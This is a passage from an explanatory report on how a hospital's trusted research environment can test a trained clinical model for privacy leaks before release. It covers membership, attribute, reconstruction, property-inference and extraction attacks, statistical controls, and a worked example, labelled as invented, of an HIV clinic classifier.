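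| Should fail on | Two groups with the same share | A model trained on other patients | A service that gives random answers |

The property inference module can't measure a success rate on the hospital's one finished model, because the attacker makes only one guess per model about which of two shares of the training records has a given property. To measure the rate, the tester has to train many models with the same settings, some on data with one share and some on data with the other. This tests the training procedure rather than the particular model the researcher wants to release.

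This also uses up data. Suppose 35% of the clinic's 10,000 patients are women, and the tester wants to know whether an outsider could tell 30% from 50%. She splits the patients in half so that the attacker's shadow models and the test models share no records. Each half has 1,750 women, so a dataset with 50% women can have at most 3,500 patients, and the test models learn from about a third as many patients as the real one. Smaller datasets encourage overfitting, and Duddu and colleagues found evidence that overfitted models leak less about such statistics, so the test could understate the risk.

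For reconstruction, the tester must decide how close a reconstructed record has to be to count as a match. She could borrow SACRO-ML's 10% rule for numbers and require exact matches for categories. The comparison with held-back patients is essential because an attack that produces typical patient records will match some people by chance.

The average reconstruction error can be misleading. Waheed and colleagues' attack on celebrity faces had an error of about 0.2, while a similar attack in earlier work had about 0.1. The earlier model sorted faces into eight categories instead of two, so each category was less varied and an average face came closer to its members. The lower error therefore did not mean that the earlier model leaked more.

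A test of model extraction also needs more than one measure. A copy can agree with an inaccurate model by repeating its mistakes, so Amulet reports both how often the two models agree and how often they agree on the right answer. In the experiment where stronger adversarial training of a face classifier raised overall agreement to almost 100%, agreement on the right answer fell from 84% to 66%.

#### Models that should fail and models that should pass

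If an attack finds nothing, the model may be safe or the tester may have made a mistake in the code. Running the same attack on a model known to leak can help distinguish the two. Waheed and colleagues checked Amulet's version of LiRA this way. They deliberately overfitted an image classifier until it correctly classified about 94% of its training images and 77% of new ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the full attack found 2.7% of members. The offline version found 0.8%, slightly fewer than the 1% that random flagging would find. A tester who planned to use only the offline version would have learned from this check that its failure to find members is weak evidence that a model is safe.

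Planted canaries can show how sensitive an attack is. If the tester trains a copy of the model with 100 canaries and LiRA finds 60 of them, she knows the attack misses many records even when they are unusually exposed.

She also needs a case where the attack should find nothing. SACRO-ML's worst-case attack includes a simple version of this check, in which it also runs on artificial predictions and reports those results next to the real ones. This can reveal a fault in the attack but not a badly chosen comparison group. For example, if the held-back patients all attended the clinic a year later than the training patients and took newer drugs, an attack could separate the two groups without detecting membership.

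To check for this, the tester can train a model on entirely different patients and attack it using the original two groups. Neither group is in this model's training data, so if the attack clearly does better than chance, the groups must differ in some way other than membership.

#### Attacks that the researcher has not seen

SACRO-ML lets the researcher attack her own model during development, which helps her find problems early. But the hospital should then reserve some attacks for the final test, as the work on manipulated images suggests.

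Keeping some attacks private can conflict with openness. HIC's *Guidance on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Models in our TRE* says that researchers need to understand more about how the environment checks outputs. The hospital could publish the aims it tests for, the measures it uses and its pass marks, and keep only some of the attacks private.

A held-back attack also loses much of its value once the researcher learns that her model failed it. If she changes the model and resubmits it, the tester needs another unseen attack, and her report should say how many versions she has tested.

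#### Many tests

Suppose the tester runs the attribute attack on 40 columns and tests each result at the 5% significance level. A model with no leaks would fail about two of the tests on average. If the tests were independent, it would fail at least one with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{40} \approx 87\%.$$

The standard Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each column has to reach the 0.125% level. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. But it makes real leaks harder to detect, and for the hospital a missed leak is worse than a false alarm. When a test reaches the 5% level, the tester can instead repeat it on other patients, and claim that the model leaks only if a result reaches the stricter level.

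A claim that the model passed also needs a correction for the number of attacks. If one attack fails in all $n$ trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on its success rate. To be 95% sure that the limits for ten attacks all hold, the tester needs 99.5% confidence in each one, which raises the limit to about $5.3/n$. With 300 failures for each attack, she can rule out success rates above about 1.8%, compared with 1% for a single attack.

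#### Cheap checks first

Preen and Smith recommend checking settings and structure before running LiRA, and the same order suits a larger suite. The settings check takes seconds. QMIA and the attribute attack can come next because they need no shadow models, with LiRA and property inference last. SACRO-ML has also offered a way to stop repeating an attack once a chosen measure crosses a limit.

Stopping at the first clear failure saves more time for some types of model than others, because training times differ. If a random forest takes six seconds to train, LiRA with 128 shadow models takes about 13 minutes and property inference with 300 models takes half an hour, so the hospital might as well run both tests. If a neural network takes an hour to train, the same tests take 128 and 300 hours, and stopping early can save days.

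Quick structural checks save time safely only if models that pass them go on to the next test. Suppose the staff of a busy environment run only these checks on low-risk projects. If 20 of 100 such models leak and the checks catch 15, the staff will release five leaky models. The checks were also designed around membership inference, so a model that passes them still needs tests for property inference and the other attack aims.

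### Guidance for the whole project

Some of these steps are impossible if the tester first hears about the model after it is finished. For example, if the researcher has trained it on every patient, there are no unseen records left for the attacks. The published guidance therefore starts much earlier than the release test.

GRAIMATTER, a British project on releasing models from research environments, produced DARE UK's *Recommendations for disclosure control of trained Machine Learning (ML) models* (2022). The report makes separate recommendations for before a project starts, while it is running, and when the researcher asks to release the model. GRAIMATTER also invited members of the public to share their concerns, which could help a hospital decide, for instance, whether a medical pattern is too sensitive to publish.

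The RELEASE-AI framework, which Crespi-Boixader and colleagues published in July 2026, covers six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of its 28 statements has a responsible person or group and a priority of must, should or could. The framework sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how much harm a leak would do. A hospital extending its suite could use its project's tier to decide how many attacks to run and how strong the evidence from them must be.

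Staffing may be a harder problem. In 2023, Ritchie and colleagues described checking machine learning models as very much a specialist activity, and a suite with six aims needs more expertise than one with two. Several environments could share the work of writing and checking the modules.

### The hospital's classifier

The following example applies the procedure to the hospital. All of its numbers are invented for illustration.

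Before training starts, the hospital decides that an outsider might want to learn whether Daniel was in the training data, whether he attends the clinic, whether he has hepatitis C, what his whole record contains, or what share of the clinic's patients inject drugs. The researcher is asking to publish the file, so the tester assumes that attackers will have the weights. She leaves out model extraction, because anyone who downloads the file already has the model. An attack is plausible and could reveal that someone has HIV, so the project goes in the highest tier and gets the full suite.

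The researcher builds a random forest that allows leaves with as few as three patients. The hospital requires at least ten, so the model fails the settings check before anyone runs an attack on it. She retrains it with a minimum of ten and submits it again.

The tester first checks her attacks. In a copy of the model trained with 100 canaries, LiRA finds 70 and a label-only attack finds 40. On a forest trained on other patients, neither does better than chance. She then attacks the real model, using records from 2,000 patients in the training data and 2,000 who were held back. Both membership attacks use a cut-off that allows a 0.1% false positive rate. The researcher has not seen the label-only attack before.

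| What an outsider wants to know | Attack | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was Daniel in the training data? | LiRA, 128 shadow models | Finds 3 of 2,000 members | 2 expected by chance |
| Was Daniel in the training data? | Label-only attack | Finds 2 of 2,000 members | 2 expected by chance |
| Does he have hepatitis C? | SACRO-ML's attribute attack | Right for 12% of training patients | Right for 8% of held-back patients |
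| What does his record contain? | Reconstruction from the weights | Matches 6 training patients | Matches 7 held-back patients |
| Does he attend the clinic? | Fit between the model and his details | Right 75% of the time | Right 61% of the time without the model |
| What share of patients inject drugs? | Property inference, 20% or 30% | Right for 91 of 100 test models | 50 expected by chance |

A checker who saw only the LiRA result would probably approve the model, but the attribute attack's result is a reason not to. The attack guessed correctly for 240 training patients and 160 held-back ones. Chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 50,000 tries, so it is strong evidence even after a correction for 40 columns.

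The reduction of Yeom and colleagues turns the attribute attack into a membership attack that flags 12% of members and 8% of non-members. LiRA missed this leak at its strict cut-off. The leak gives only weak evidence about any one person, since 60% of the people flagged would be members if the two groups were equally large, but it shows that the model still depends on which patients were in its training data.

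The researcher raises the minimum leaf size to 25 and resubmits the model, and the tester runs the whole suite again. The attribute attack now succeeds on 8.4% of training patients and 8.0% of held-back ones, a ratio of 1.05. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. The true gap could still be as much as 1.8 percentage points, which the hospital decides it can accept.

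Larger leaves do not change the other two results. The model still lets an employer tell clinic patients from other people 75% of the time, an advantage of

$$\frac{0.75 - 0.61}{1 - 0.61} \approx 0.36.$$

It does this because admissions follow different patterns among people with HIV, so more hardening of the same kind will not help. The property inference result has a similar cause. The checker therefore does not let the researcher publish the file.

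The hospital then considers keeping the model on its own server and giving accounts only to staff at approved hospitals, so Daniel's employer would not have one. This changes the list of aims, so the tester returns to the first step. Extraction now matters, because someone with an account could copy the model and pass the copy on. Suppose a copy trained on a year's permitted queries agrees with the original on 96% of new patients, while a model trained on another hospital's own data agrees on 84%. An insider could get most of what the hospital refused to publish. If the query limit is cut to one-tenth, the copy agrees on only 85%. The checker approves the service with the lower limit, a licence that forbids copying, and a new test whenever the researcher retrains the model.

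### When testing cannot settle the matter

If the hospital worries about unknown attacks on individual patients, it could also ask for a formal guarantee of differential privacy. Random forests do not train by gradients, so the researcher could not add DP-SGD to hers. She would have to switch to a neural network or logistic regression, or use a differentially private method for trees, and she would probably lose some accuracy. The guarantee would not stop an employer from using what the model has learned about people with HIV in general.

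Restricting access can help with that problem by limiting who can use the pattern. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* describes this approach at Dementias Platform UK, a research data service. The paper reports that the platform's developers built secure hosting for models, so that outside teams can validate a model without taking it away, and tools for federated learning, in which several organisations train a model together while each keeps its own data. These organisations still have to decide who may have the final model.

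Refusing any access to the model gives the strongest protection, but Smith and colleagues point out that this stops other scientists from reproducing the results. The researcher could still publish her code and settings once someone has checked that they contain no patient data. Other hospitals could then train the same kind of model on their own patients' data, and each would have to test its version before releasing it.
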